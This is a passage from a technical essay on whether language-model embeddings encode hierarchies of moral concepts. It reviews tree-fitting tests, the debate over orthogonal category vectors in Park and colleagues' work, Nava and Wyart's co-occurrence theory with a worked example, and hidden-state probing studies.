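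A tree fits Landy and Bartels's relatedness scores for eight kinds of behaviour much better than that, with a cophenetic correlation of 0.94. But a model with no groups fits equally well, with a correlation of 0.95. It gives each category one number for how closely that category relates to all the others, and predicts each pair's score by adding the two numbers. The tree fits mainly because authority is close to most other categories and purity is close to none, so the high correlation is no evidence that the categories form nested groups.

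The *four-point condition* is a stricter test. Distances fit some tree exactly, with branches of any length, if every four items satisfy

$$d(x,y)+d(z,w)\le\max\{d(x,z)+d(y,w),\;d(x,w)+d(y,z)\}$$

Four items can be split into two pairs in three ways, and each split has a sum, the distance within one pair plus the distance within the other. If the distances fit a tree perfectly, the two largest sums are equal. The gap between the largest and middle sums, divided by the gap between the largest and smallest, measures the departure from a tree. This ratio is 0 for a perfect fit and averages 0.5 if the three sums vary independently.

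| Four items | The three sums | Departure |
|---|---|---|
| Points 1, 2, 3 and 4 on a line | 2, 4, 4 | 0 |
| Four values evenly spaced around a ring, counting steps | 2, 2, 4 | 1 |
| Kindness, cruelty, fairness and cheating (the topic version in the first section) | 1.0, 2.4, 3.2 | 0.36 |
| Care, fairness, loyalty and authority (100 minus Landy and Bartels's scores) | 89, 91, 93 | 0.5 |

The line passes perfectly because it is a tree without side branches, so passing this test doesn't show that the items form groups. The four words fail because grouping them by valence gives different pairs than grouping them by topic. In Landy and Bartels's data, the theory of individualizing and binding groups predicts that care–fairness plus loyalty–authority will give the smallest sum. That sum is the largest, at 93, though all three are so close that no pairing has much support.

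Charles Kemp and Joshua Tenenbaum compared whole shapes in *The Discovery of Structural Form* (2008). Their program considers eight forms, including flat clusters, chains, rings, trees and grids, and scores a structure $S$ of form $F$ on data $D$ by

$$P(S,F\mid D)\propto P(D\mid S)\,P(S\mid F)\,P(F)$$

The first factor measures how well the structure accounts for the data, the second penalizes extra clusters, and the third gives every form the same prior probability. The program chose a tree for animals, a ring for colours, and a chain from liberal to conservative for the votes of US Supreme Court judges. Researchers could use it to test whether a ring scores higher than a tree for moral words, but even the best of the eight forms may fit badly.

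### Right angles in WordNet

Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) made the best-known case for a geometric hierarchy inside language models in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*. They studied "is-a" relations, such as a mammal being an animal, and argued that the vector from a parent concept to its child is at right angles to the parent's vector.

They worked with unembedding vectors and *whitened* them first:

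$$g(y)=\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1/2}\,(\gamma(y)-\bar\gamma)$$

Here $\gamma(y)$ is the unembedding vector of token $y$ and $\bar\gamma$ is the average over the vocabulary. The formula rescales the space so that the vocabulary's unembedding vectors have equal variance in every direction. The model's scores depend only on the product of the hidden state with each unembedding vector, so reversing the rescaling on the hidden states leaves every probability unchanged. The model's output therefore gives no reason to prefer angles in the original space to angles in the whitened one. This is also a reason to be cautious about interpreting cosines between raw unembedding vectors.

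In this space, each category gets a vector $\ell$, which is roughly the average of its words' vectors. The argument for right angles starts from what a vector for "animal" should do. Adding it to the hidden state should make animal words more likely than others without changing the odds between mammals and birds. Adding a vector $v$ changes the log odds between two words by $v\cdot(g(y_1)-g(y_0))$, so the animal vector must have the same product with every animal word. The step from animal to mammal only makes distinctions among animals, which gives

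$$\ell_{\text{animal}}\cdot(\ell_{\text{mammal}}-\ell_{\text{animal}})=0$$

Park and colleagues tested this on more than 900 noun and verb categories from WordNet in Gemma 2B, and repeated the noun tests in LLaMA-3-8B. The cosines were close to zero, as predicted, but only with whitening. They also estimated each category's vector from 70% of its words. The other 30% usually had about the expected inner product with that vector, while random words had an inner product near zero.

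They then added the vector that points from plant to animal. It raised the log odds of animal words against plant words by 5.13 on average, but changed those of reptiles against mammals by only −0.06. The log odds change by the same product whatever the text, so this result follows from the geometry and isn't separate evidence about behaviour. The change for reptiles against mammals also had a standard deviation of 1.22, so the vector did shift the odds between many individual mammals and reptiles despite the small average.

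### Joy, sadness and nonsense

The blog post *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense* tried the method on categories where the pattern shouldn't appear. ChatGPT supplied words for six emotions and five sets of unrelated things, such as "toaster", "penguin" and "jelly". Joy appeared to be at right angles to sadness, rather than pointing in the opposite direction as expected. The nonsense sets showed the same right angles as the animals. They also formed a *simplex*, a shape with one corner per category, such as a triangle for three categories. Park and colleagues had presented such shapes as the geometry of categories.

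Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues, in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, developed the criticism and found the same geometry in a random, untrained unembedding matrix. They explain it by the number of dimensions:

1. Random vectors in 2,048 dimensions are almost at right angles, with cosines of about 0.02 in size. A category vector built from unrelated words will therefore be nearly perpendicular to most others.
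2. Whitening pushes vectors further apart. If a model had no more tokens than dimensions, whitening could put all of them at right angles, and the theorem would then hold for any invented hierarchy.
3. A simplex is almost unavoidable. Three points form a triangle unless they lie on a line, and points in a high-dimensional space almost never line up.

Gemma has about 256,000 token vectors in 2,048 dimensions, so whitening can't make them all perpendicular. If the vectors have similar lengths, though, it does bring the average squared cosine across the whole vocabulary down to about 1/2048, the level for random vectors. Particular pairs can still be close, so it is better to ask whether related categories remain close than whether most vectors are perpendicular.

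Kiho Park replied that the plot of joy and sadness was made without estimating a vector for joy. Using the same words as the critics, he found a cosine of 0.22 between the joy and sadness vectors, about ten times the typical size for random vectors. The two are neither opposite nor perpendicular, which is unsurprising because words for opposite emotions appear in many of the same contexts. He also reported a cosine of 0.68 between the sadness vector and the difference vector from joy to sadness. We can learn little from this result, since the cosine would be about 0.71 even if the joy and sadness vectors were unrelated and of equal length.

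Park agreed that the first version of the paper had too few baselines and pointed to three new ones. The weakest gives each category a random parent. The cosines are then far from zero, which Park took as a sign that high dimensions alone don't explain the right angles. However, two perpendicular vectors $u$ and $v$ of equal length give

$$\cos(u-v,\,v)=-\frac{1}{\sqrt2}\approx-0.71$$

Pure noise fails this baseline too, because subtracting an unrelated parent from a child puts the parent's reverse into the difference.

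Another baseline shuffles the vectors among the words, and the right angles remain, as the critics would expect. Park and colleagues trace this to the overlap between the word lists. For example, a child category could contain "mercy", "gravel" and "Tuesday", and its parent could contain those words plus "violin", "Norway" and "soup". If all six vectors have length 1 and are perpendicular, the dot product of the child's average and the parent's average is 1/6, and so is the squared length of the parent's average. The difference between these two values is zero, so the vector from the parent's average to the child's is perpendicular to the parent's average, even though the hierarchy is nonsense.

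The most informative baseline breaks this overlap by drawing 70% of the words separately for each category. The cosines for shuffled vectors then fall to about −0.2. This is close to the values calculated for random vectors, which are −0.24 if the parent has twice as many words as the child and −0.19 if it has three times as many. The cosines for the real vectors stay near zero, so the words in these categories must have something in common that doesn't depend on which of them are sampled.

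That is good evidence for the categories, but it says much less about how they nest. Suppose $a$ and $b$ are the vectors of two real categories and their parent is the midpoint, $(a+b)/2$. The product of the parent with the step to $a$ is

$$\frac{a+b}{2}\cdot\frac{a-b}{2}=\frac{\|a\|^2-\|b\|^2}{4}$$

This is zero whenever $a$ and $b$ have the same length, whatever the angle between them. If care, fairness and authority had vectors of similar length, a parent made of care and fairness would pass the test, and so would one made of care and authority. We therefore can't use right angles to choose between rival groupings of moral foundations.

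Shuffling removed the cosine similarity between the vectors of categories with a common parent, such as birds and mammals, so this measure can distinguish the original data from shuffled data. This result and the success on held-out words are the parts of the paper that best withstand the criticism. A commenter on *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense* drew tokens at random from Gemma's vocabulary and found another difference. The random sets still formed simplices, but their corners were closer to the centre than those of the animal categories. Unrelated vectors partly cancel when averaged, so the length of a category's vector may be more informative than the shape the vectors form.

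Nava and Wyart's co-occurrence account could also explain the surviving structure, since it doesn't need concept directions to be exactly perpendicular. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) points out that the method is also limited to the last layer and to concepts with single-token names. It therefore can't handle "filial piety".

In general, the angle between two directions is hard to interpret without further assumptions. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that different features can have almost the same direction, and that the direction representing a feature can be almost perpendicular to the direction used to read it. Limits on the vectors' lengths rule out both possibilities. Comparing the angles with people's ratings or the model's behaviour also helps. Kozlowski and Boutyline, who did not whiten their vectors, found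 that the cosines between their axes closely followed the correlations between people's ratings on the same scales. The cosines also predicted how much moving a word along one axis would change the model's answers about another.

### Checking communities against outside facts

Khatir and colleagues used lists of names and places to check groups in input embeddings. On UMAP's graph of nearest neighbours, they ran the Louvain method, which looks for communities with many internal links by trying to maximize *modularity*:

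$$Q=\frac{1}{2m}\sum_{i,j}\left[A_{ij}-\frac{k_ik_j}{2m}\right]\delta(c_i,c_j)$$

$A_{ij}$ is the weight of the link between tokens $i$ and $j$, $k_i$ is the total weight of token $i$'s links, and $m$ is the total weight of all links. The last term is 1 for two tokens in the same community and 0 otherwise. The subtraction removes the amount of linking expected in a random network, but it doesn't correct for searching many possible partitions for the best one, which can have a high $Q$ even in a random network.

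The number of communities depends on $k$ in other models as much as it does in ALBERT. Lowering $k$ from 100 to 50 raised the number from 1 to 1,203 in T5, an older language model from Google, and from 9 to 1,157 in GloVe's static vectors.

The outside lists are better evidence. In ALBERT, the communities of personal and place names had an average precision of 0.81 at $k=75$ and 0.76 at $k=50$ and $k=25$. English names are so common in the vocabulary that a fair baseline would be random groups of names of the same size, not zero. The order of years is more striking. Of the 203 year tokens between 1816 and 2021, 96% were among the three nearest neighbours of both the year before and the year after. If the years were in random order, this would be true of about one in 4,500.

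Separately trained models also shared many neighbours. The largest ALBERT model and a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 model shared 55% of a token's three nearest neighbours and 44% of its 50 nearest. For the 70-billion and 3-billion versions of Llama 3, the overlap was 56% for the three nearest and 27% for the 50 nearest. Random embeddings would share almost none, so this overlap did not come from a clustering program, though similar training text could have produced it. The higher overlap among the closest neighbours suggests that the lowest branches of a moral tree are probably more reproducible than the top ones, where theories of morality differ most.

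Khatir and colleagues also replaced the embeddings of a group of Indian and Pakistani names with random draws around the group's average, then retrained the models on a grammar task. The fairness score of the smallest ALBERT model rose from 0.26 to 0.74. A similar edit to an unrelated group of tokens would show how much of the gain depended on choosing these names.

In *The Geometry of Concepts*, Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024) grouped about 16,000 sparse autoencoder features from Gemma 2 2B in two ways, by which features were active in the same stretches of text and by the cosines between their directions. They measured how well the two groupings agreed using adjusted mutual information (AMI), then shuffled the cosine-based labels and measured again. The real agreement was 954 standard deviations above the shuffled result. A classifier that predicted the text-based groups from the features'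 directions beat the same classifier given random directions by 74 standard deviations. These results rule out chance but don't measure how close the match is, since even a slight match among 16,000 features can be many standard deviations from zero.

Li and colleagues also found that the first principal component of Gemma's earliest hidden states mostly tracked word length, which obscured relations such as the one between countries and their capitals. Moral nouns have similar distractors, such as the endings shared by "kindness" and "fairness" or by "loyalty" and "honesty". The team removed distractors with a method that uses category labels to find the directions that best separate the groups. When there are more dimensions than words, this method can separate even arbitrary groups, so it needs its own test with shuffled labels.

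### Controls for a moral clustering study

A study that claims to recover a moral hierarchy should include at least these controls:

- **Random vectors.** Generate as many random vectors as there are moral words, with the same average and covariance as the model's vocabulary. Run every step on them, including any projection, and publish the resulting trees at the same scale. Matching the covariance matters because real embeddings often sit in a narrow cone.
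- **Ordinary words.** Cluster sets of nonmoral abstract nouns with similar frequency, length and endings. If "software" and "harvest" words give equally clear trees, the moral tree isn't special.
- **Shuffled labels.** Recompute AMI or probe accuracy with the foundation labels in random order, and report the size of the difference as well as its significance.
- **Wrong parents.** Compare the theory's higher groups with every rival grouping of the same sizes. Five foundations can split into a pair and a trio in only ten ways, so the theory's split would come first by luck one time in ten. Repeating the test in several models helps less than it seems to, because they learn from similar text.
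- **Separate words.** Use different words to estimate a parent and its child, so that overlapping lists can't create a relation between them.
- **Other shapes.** Report how well a ring, flat clusters and a model with no groups fit the same distances.
- **The original space.** Repeat the analysis without whitening or projection, and explain any result that appears only with them.

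## How word co-occurrence produces hierarchies

Comparisons with random vectors and shuffled labels can show that a tree of words isn't a by-product of the clustering program, but not where the tree comes from. The simplest explanation is that related words appear near each other in text. Nava and Wyart developed this idea into a theory that predicts which divisions in a tree should be most prominent.

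### From counts to vectors

Let $P_{ij}$ be the probability that words $i$ and $j$ occur near each other, and $P_i$ the probability of word $i$ on its own. Nava and Wyart normalize the counts like this:

$$M^\star_{ij}=\frac{P_{ij}-P_iP_j}{\frac12\,(P_{ij}+P_iP_j)}$$

A pair of words that co-occurs as often as chance predicts scores 0. A pair that co-occurs twice as often scores 0.67, and one that co-occurs ten times as often scores 1.64. Scores stay between −2 and 2, and a pair that never co-occurs scores −2. For pairs close to chance, the score nearly equals pointwise mutual information, the logarithm of $P_{ij}/(P_iP_j)$. Pointwise mutual information has no lower limit and is minus infinity for a pair that never co-occurs.

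This matrix matters because of a result about how word2vec learns. Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, studied an approximation of word2vec's training objective that behaves very similarly in practice. They solved it exactly, so the final vectors follow from the corpus statistics alone. The solution uses the *eigenvectors* of $M^\star$. An eigenvector here is a pattern of scores, one per word, that multiplication by the matrix only stretches or shrinks. The stretching factor is its *eigenvalue*. If $\phi_\mu(i)$ is the score of word $i$ in pattern $\mu$ and $\lambda_\mu$ is the eigenvalue, the word's vector has the entries

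$$W_{i\mu}=\sqrt{\lambda_\mu}\;\phi_\mu(i)$$

Patterns with large eigenvalues therefore have the most influence on which words are close together. An embedding with few dimensions keeps only the patterns with the largest eigenvalues.

Language models train on a different task, predicting the next token. *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction* (Zhao and Thrampoulidis, 2025) derives a similar result for that task, using a table of which words ever follow which contexts. Zhao and Thrampoulidis also trained a model on artificial sentences of the form "The organism that [attribute] is [subject]". The largest component of the table separated plants from animals, and the second separated mammals from other animals. Their theory implies that models learn the larger components sooner. The theory is seriously limited as an account of real models because it assumes at least as many dimensions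 as words, and Gemma 2B has far fewer dimensions than words.

### Two theorems about trees

Nava and Wyart's main assumption is that how often two words meet depends, on average, on how many links separate them in WordNet's "is-a" hierarchy:

$$P_{ij}=P_iP_j\left[\tilde C(\mathrm{dist}(i,j))+\varepsilon_{ij}\right]$$

The function $\tilde C$ is the same for all pairs, and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ covers whatever is specific to one pair. The assumption was tested on English Wikipedia by counting pairs up to 16 words apart, with closer pairs given more weight. The average of $M^\star$ fell roughly exponentially with distance $d$ in the hierarchy, and the fitted curve was $1.967\,e^{-1.235\,d}$. This curve implies that a word and its parent co-occur about 1.8 times as often as chance predicts, two children of the same parent about 1.18 times as often, and words three links apart only about 1.05 times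 as often.

If we ignore $\varepsilon_{ij}$, each entry of $M^\star$ depends only on the distance between the corresponding two words. For a regular tree, in which all words at the same level have the same number of children, two theorems follow.

**The eigenvectors reflect the tree's branches.** They can be chosen so that each is either a depth pattern or a split pattern. A depth pattern gives all words at the same level the same score. A split pattern contrasts the branches below one branching point and gives every other word a score of zero. Because the tree is symmetric, any word outside that point's subtree is equally far from matching words on the two sides, so their positive and negative contributions cancel.

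**Broad splits come before fine ones.** If the similarity is positive and falls with distance, the largest eigenvalue belongs to a depth pattern in which all the scores have the same sign. Each branching point also has a leading split pattern, and the eigenvalue of this pattern is at least as large for a branching point higher in the tree as for one lower down. This is because a higher split has more words on each side, and the similarities among those words add to the eigenvalue.

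### Seven virtues

A small tree shows both theorems at work. It is invented, and so are the similarities.

```
virtue
├── benevolence
│   ├── kindness
│   └── generosity
└── justice
    ├── fairness
    └── impartiality
```

Let the similarity of two words be $2^{-d}$, where $d$ is the number of links between them. A word has similarity 1 with itself, 1/2 with its parent, 1/4 with its sibling, and 1/16 with a word at the far end of the other branch.

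For the root split, give every word in the benevolence branch a score of 1, every word in the justice branch −1, and virtue 0. To multiply by the matrix, take one word at a time and add up all the scores, each weighted by that word's similarity to it. For kindness, the terms for kindness, benevolence, generosity, justice, fairness and impartiality are

$$1+\tfrac12+\tfrac14-\tfrac18-\tfrac1{16}-\tfrac1{16}=1.5$$

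For benevolence, with its two children and then the justice branch, they are

$$1+\tfrac12+\tfrac12-\tfrac14-\tfrac18-\tfrac18=1.5$$

Generosity also gives 1.5, every word in the justice branch gives −1.5, and virtue gives 0 because it is equally close to both branches. The matrix therefore multiplies the whole pattern by 1.5, which is the pattern's eigenvalue.

The lower split between kindness and generosity gives kindness a score of 1, generosity −1 and every other word 0. The sum for kindness is $1-\frac14=0.75$, and the two terms cancel for words elsewhere in the tree. The split between fairness and impartiality works the same way.

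| Pattern | Scores | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|
| Depth | virtue 1, benevolence and justice 0.97, the other four 0.67 | 2.64 |
| Root split | benevolence branch 1, justice branch −1, virtue 0 | 1.5 |
| Benevolence split | kindness 1, generosity −1, the rest 0 | 0.75 |
| Justice split | fairness 1, impartiality −1, the rest 0 | 0.75 |

The remaining three eigenvalues are 0.66, 0.375 and 0.32. PCA first subtracts the average vector, which removes most of the depth pattern and leaves the splits unchanged. The root split then becomes the first component, with about 34% of the variance, and the two lower splits have about 17% each. PCA thus recovers the main division, between benevolence and justice, from the similarities alone.

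The factor of two between the eigenvalues of the root split and the lower splits depends on how fast similarity falls. With the steeper curve from Wikipedia, the factor is only about 1.5. The order stays the same, but less noise would be enough to change it.

Noise affects the lower splits first. Their eigenvalues are equal, so any mixture of their eigenvectors is also an eigenvector, and slight noise in the counts determines which mixture appears. One mixture might put kindness and fairness on one side and generosity and impartiality on the other. This axis is an arbitrary combination of two unrelated splits, but a reader could easily find a meaning in it, perhaps everyday virtues against lofty ones. Nava and Wyart therefore compare whole groups of eigenvectors with the theory instead of single ones.

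A dendrogram would represent this tree less well than PCA does. The closest pairs are parents and children, so Ward's method would start by merging something like benevolence with kindness, and virtue would have to go into one branch or the other. Clustering only the four most specific words avoids this problem. Cosine similarity also doesn't show which of two words is more general. *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (2026) points out that no symmetric measure can, since a dog is an animal but an animal needn't be a dog.

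### Tests on word2vec and Gemma

To test the theory, Nava and Wyart needed many regular trees of real words. They took the WordNet nouns that Gemma stores as single tokens and gave each one sense, which left 11,735 words. When a WordNet concept had several parents, they kept the one that put it deepest in the hierarchy. Only 21 words had enough descendants to be the root of a binary tree with four levels and 15 words, and Nava and Wyart sampled up to 5,000 such trees for each root.

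For each tree they compared the top $k$ eigenvectors that the theory predicts, $V_k$, with the top $k$ from the real vectors, $U_k$:

$$g(k)=\frac1k\,\|U_k^\top V_k\|_F^2$$

The score is 1 if the two sets span the same space, and averages $k/15$ if the real patterns point in random directions. How noise has mixed tied patterns doesn't affect the score, as long as the first $k$ patterns include all or none of each tied group.

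The first test used word2vec-style vectors computed directly from the Wikipedia counts. In an example tree of organisms, the first pattern had the same sign everywhere, as the theory predicts, and later patterns split the tree from broad groups to fine ones. Across the sampled trees, the vectors matched the theory much better than a baseline that shuffled them among all the words. The unembedding vectors of Gemma 2B also matched far better than the baseline, with or without whitening.

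That baseline is fairly easy to beat, because 15 kinds of organism have much more in common than 15 random words. A second baseline keeps the same 15 vectors and shuffles only their positions in the tree. The real arrangement beat this one too, which is better evidence because it shows that the vectors fit their particular places in the hierarchy. There were 144 words that could serve as roots of smaller, seven-word trees, and the match beat the within-tree shuffle for most of them. Replacing the exponential curve with a power law made no important difference.

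Neither baseline tests a rival hierarchy. WordNet's tree with one or two words moved to different branches might match the vectors about as well as the original, and moral theories often differ on such placements.

Hidden states gave a much weaker match, though still above the baselines. Nava and Wyart fed single words such as "Animal" to Gemma 2B and Llama 3.2 1B and took the hidden state at the middle layer. They did not search for the best layer or prompt, and a single word gives a model little context, so the figures probably understate how much of the hierarchy hidden states contain. But the theory fits best for vectors that ignore context, while most of the moral clustering studies that use language models rely on hidden states or sentence embeddings.

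### Right angles from counts

The theory also offers an explanation for the nearly right angles that Park and colleagues found between a category's vector and the step to one of its subcategories. Nava and Wyart used the fitted curve to build vectors whose similarities depended only on WordNet distance, then ran the same test on them. The angles were again close to 90 degrees.

The same is true of the seven virtues. If each category's vector is the plain average of its words, the step from the virtue category to the benevolence category has a cosine of −0.03 with the virtue vector. This is nearly, but not exactly, a right angle, even without noise. If we wrongly put kindness under justice, the cosine for that step is −0.56.

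In the larger test too, giving categories random parents moved the cosines well away from zero, both in Gemma and in the artificial vectors. This is evidence against the strongest version of the claim that the pattern is trivial, which is that any two concepts would produce it. It shows little more than that, because pure noise gives the same result. Nava and Wyart report that the stricter control, with shuffled vectors and separate words for parent and child, also moved the angles away from 90 degrees.

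The co-occurrence model builds its artificial vectors from WordNet's tree and one curve for how quickly co-occurrence falls with distance, not from counts of actual word pairs. The experiment therefore shows that right angles appear if co-occurrence counts follow the tree. The decay curve and the word2vec test provide evidence that real counts do follow it, at least roughly. Results from the artificial vectors also varied more than Gemma's, so the model reproduces the general pattern better than the details.

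### Why counts and real structure can go together

Nava and Wyart seem right that the broad-to-fine structure needs no special mechanism, since word2vec learns only from which words appear near each other and still has the same structure as Gemma. They also write that this organization may be useful for a model's function "but is not driven by it". That goes a little further than the evidence, because training could also strengthen the pattern for other reasons, even though co-occurrence counts are enough to produce it.

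The same result supports the claim that the tree is real in the linguistic sense. Lexicographers built WordNet from the meanings of words, without looking at vectors. Its tree appears in the counts because owls are birds, so people who write about owls also write about birds. Shuffling the words removes the match. The counts can therefore explain the tree without a mechanism in the model, but that explanation still depends on what the words mean.

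Word co-occurrence also produces other shapes, which makes its role in producing hierarchies more plausible. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) explain why the names of the months form a circle in embeddings. How often two months occur together depends mainly on how far apart they are in the year, and this symmetry produces the circle, just as a tree's symmetry produces its splits. When they set all the month–month entries in the Wikipedia matrix to show no association, the months still formed a circle in the right order in vectors with 1,000 dimensions.

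The circle of months survives because the season affects many other words. "Ski" occurs more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" does the opposite. A few such seasonal words were enough to put the months in order, but number words such as "one" and "seventeen" were not. The counts thus reflect something outside language, the time of year, through its effect on thousands of words. A tree of virtues might be robust in the same way. Deleting every sentence that contains both "kindness" and "generosity" might leave them close together, because both still occur near "gift" and "stranger".

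In *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026) extended the theory to other symmetries and tested it on the night sky. They counted which names of celestial objects occur together in four old astronomy books, about 131,000 tokens in total. From these counts alone, they recovered positions on a sphere that roughly matched the true ones, with an average cosine of 0.55 and a median of 0.68 between the recovered and real directions. They found the same kind of pattern in the activations of five of the seven language models they examined. Co-occurrence reflects position in the sky because books that guide readers around the stars mention neighbouring objects together.

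We have no independent measurement of moral concepts to check the hierarchy against. The co-occurrence counts might reflect how writers understand the concepts or the settings in which the words come up. Fairness and impartiality occur in writing about courts and referees, and kindness and generosity in writing about families and charities, so the settings alone could produce the same tree separating justice from benevolence that writers' understanding would.

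These results also give a better way to tell a tree from a ring than looking at a dendrogram. Suppose Schwartz's ten values sit evenly around a circle and similarity halves with each step. The first eigenvector gives all ten values the same score. The next two eigenvalues are equal, at 1.75, and the two after that are about 0.77. Plotting the words on the two eigenvectors that share the eigenvalue 1.75 gives a circle. In the tree of virtues, the contrast for the root split has a larger eigenvalue than any lower contrast. The sizes of the eigenvalues aren't enough to identify a ring, since a tree with three main branches also has two tied contrasts at the top. But plotting that tree's words on those two contrasts would give three separate clumps rather than a circle.

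### Hierarchies in hidden states

The strongest evidence that models use hierarchies comes from hidden states, where co-occurrence theory performs worst. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, by Sakata and colleagues, covers five hierarchies: locations, people, organizations, organisms and research topics. For each level of each hierarchy, the team estimated a linear map from the hidden state of a child, such as "Osaka", to that of its parent, "Japan", by measuring how small changes in the child's hidden state alter the parent's at a later layer. Inverting the map gave a direction for each parent, such as "part of Japan".

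They tested the directions on branches that had played no part in the training. For locations, for example, they trained on Europe, the Americas and Oceania and tested on Asia and Africa. A direction also had to change the model's answer. Given "Paris is part of", the researchers subtracted the direction for France, added the one for Germany, and counted a success if "Germany" became more probable than "France". These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B, next to a simpler method that just averages the hidden states of each parent's children:

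| Domain | Correct parent | Successful change of answer | Correct parent, by averaging | Successful change, by averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organizations | 0.93 | 0.57 | 0.35 | 0.07 |
| People | 0.89 | 0.65 | 0.47 | 0.10 |
| Organisms | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.18 |
| Locations | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| Research topics | 0.52 | 0.35 | 0.29 | 0.05 |

The parents were much easier to recover from how the model transforms a hidden state than from where the hidden states lie. This difference matters for clustering because k-means also relies on averages, so a clustering study could miss a hierarchy that affects the model's answers.

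The results were best with about 150 to 250 dimensions, out of roughly 3,000 to 5,000. A map trained on one domain often still identified parents in another, but its directions mostly no longer changed the answers there. The parent vectors were still arranged similarly across domains. By a measure of topological shape, hierarchical domains were on average 1.88 apart from one another and 4.87 from sets of nouns without a hierarchy. A moral hierarchy might therefore have the same shape as the animal one but use different directions, so it is risky to assume that findings about animals apply to virtues.

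These results have several limits. The team kept only relations that the model had already identified correctly in a multiple-choice test. The interventions worked less well in Qwen3 14B, the largest of the four models, with a success rate of 0.12 for organisms. Each intervention swapped one parent for another at the same level, which shows that the model uses the fact that Paris is in France, but not that it uses the whole tree, for instance to work out from "France" that Paris is in Europe. Research topics, the most abstract of the five domains and probably the most like moral concepts, had the lowest scores.

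In *H-Probes*, Dawes, Sharma and colleagues (2026) come closer to testing the tree as a whole. They trained linear probes to read a node's depth and the distance between two nodes from models' hidden states during artificial tree-navigation tasks. Performance fell when they removed the few dimensions the probes had found. They also found a similar but weaker structure in mathematical reasoning. Word counts in the training text can't have supplied a tree that exists only for a task, so models can evidently represent some hierarchies that co-occurrence doesn't explain. Nobody has shown this for a hierarchy of moral concepts.

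### Do moral words meet the assumptions?

Nava and Wyart present named results for two trees, those under the words "organism" and "cognition". Organisms are close to an ideal case, since biologists and ordinary speakers largely agree that an owl is a bird and a bird is an animal. Cognition is closer to ethics, and the theory also did well there, which is mildly encouraging, but at least four doubts about moral vocabulary remain.

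Ambiguous words are the most obvious problem. The theory requires each word to occupy one place in the tree, and Nava and Wyart say they left ambiguous words out of their analysis, but their filter can let some through. For each WordNet sense, it picks the word most often used in that sense, so a word with several senses can stay in if no other word is clearer. The filter then assigns the word one place in the tree, but the word's counts still combine all its uses in Wikipedia. "Justice" is a virtue, a kind of judge and part of the name of many government departments. "Right" and "good" are even more ambiguous. The study also covers only nouns, so it excludes the adjectives "just", "fair" and "kind".

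A second doubt is that WordNet's arrangement of virtues records lexicographers' decisions about definitions, whereas its arrangement of animals is based on biology. Even a perfect match with the tree of virtues would therefore support a hierarchy only in the linguistic sense. The theorems also hold exactly only for regular trees, and approximately for irregular ones. Only 21 roots in the whole vocabulary could support a regular tree of 15 nouns, so a researcher might struggle to find many such trees made up of moral nouns.

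A third difficulty is that moral words have other attributes that don't fit any tree. One is valence, which can separate a virtue from its opposite. *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (2025) proposes a theory of such attributes in which each word is a set of yes-or-no properties that independently affect which words appear near it. The strongest patterns in the co-occurrence counts then correspond to single properties, and the weaker ones to combinations of them.

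The tree of virtues shows how easily such an attribute can take over. Suppose kindness and fairness belong to everyday speech, and generosity and impartiality to formal writing. Add an amount $s$ to the similarity of any two of these words in the same style (and of each word with itself), and subtract $s$ for any two in different styles. The contrast between the styles started with an eigenvalue of 0.75, like the lower splits, and now has

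$$0.75+4s$$

The root split stays at 1.5, so style becomes the leading contrast once $s$ exceeds about 0.19. At that point, kindness is as similar to fairness as it used to be to generosity. In Nava and Wyart's theory, effects like this are part of $\varepsilon_{ij}$ and count as noise. Random noise mostly averages out over many words, but a difference in style shifts many pairs in the same direction, so adding words to the list may not help.

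Finally, the corpus may group moral words by topic. Karkada and colleagues found that the strongest patterns in word2vec vectors trained on Wikipedia corresponded to broad topics. An unselected list of moral words may therefore divide first into the vocabularies of law, religion and war. A researcher who expected moral foundations could mistake these for fairness, purity and loyalty, and look no further.

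All four doubts can be tested, and the first test takes little computing power. Researchers can plot $M^\star$ against WordNet distance for moral nouns alone and see whether it falls as smoothly as it does for nouns in general. Collecting the Wikipedia counts took Nava and Wyart about 48 hours on a computer with an Apple M4 chip and no separate graphics processor. If the curve is flat or ragged, the theory gives no reason to expect a moral hierarchy in the vectors, and any tree that appears needs another explanation. If it falls smoothly, researchers can then build one tree from the counts and another from the model's hidden states, using the same words. Only differences between the two trees could be evidence of something about the model that the counts don't already explain.

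## Clustering moral text without labels

The most direct test of a moral hierarchy is to cluster a model's vectors for moral sentences and only then compare the clusters with categories people recognise. Few studies have done this, and the early ones used labels sooner in the process than they appear to.

### Earlier attempts

Fitz (2023), in *Do Large GPT Models Discover Moral Dimensions in Language Representations?*, embedded sentences about fair and unfair acts with an OpenAI model based on GPT-3.5 and scored each sentence on a fairness axis built from ten phrases, such as "it was beneficial" and "it was harmful". To graph the embeddings, a program cut them into overlapping slices by score, clustered each slice separately and linked clusters that shared a sentence. The graph fell into a fair part and an unfair part. However, slicing by score meant that very fair and very unfair sentences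 could never be direct neighbours, and the break between the two parts may only mean that few sentences in the collection had middling scores.

Freire, Tan and colleagues (2024) used labels more sparingly in *Uncovering Latent Human Wellbeing in Language Model Embeddings*. They took pairs of scenarios that people had ranked by pleasantness, such as eating a sour apple and eating a laundry detergent pod, and ran PCA on the embeddings. They used labels only to decide which end of the first component counted as pleasant and where to put the threshold. For one OpenAI model, this component ranked 73.9% of the test pairs correctly, where guessing would get 50%. BERT-large, an older model trained on the full set of labels, got 74.6%.

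That is an impressive result for a single component, but Freire and colleagues acknowledge that choosing the dataset is a form of supervision. Its makers built it to isolate pleasantness, so pleasantness had a good chance of being the largest contrast. We can infer little from this result about text that also varies in other ways.

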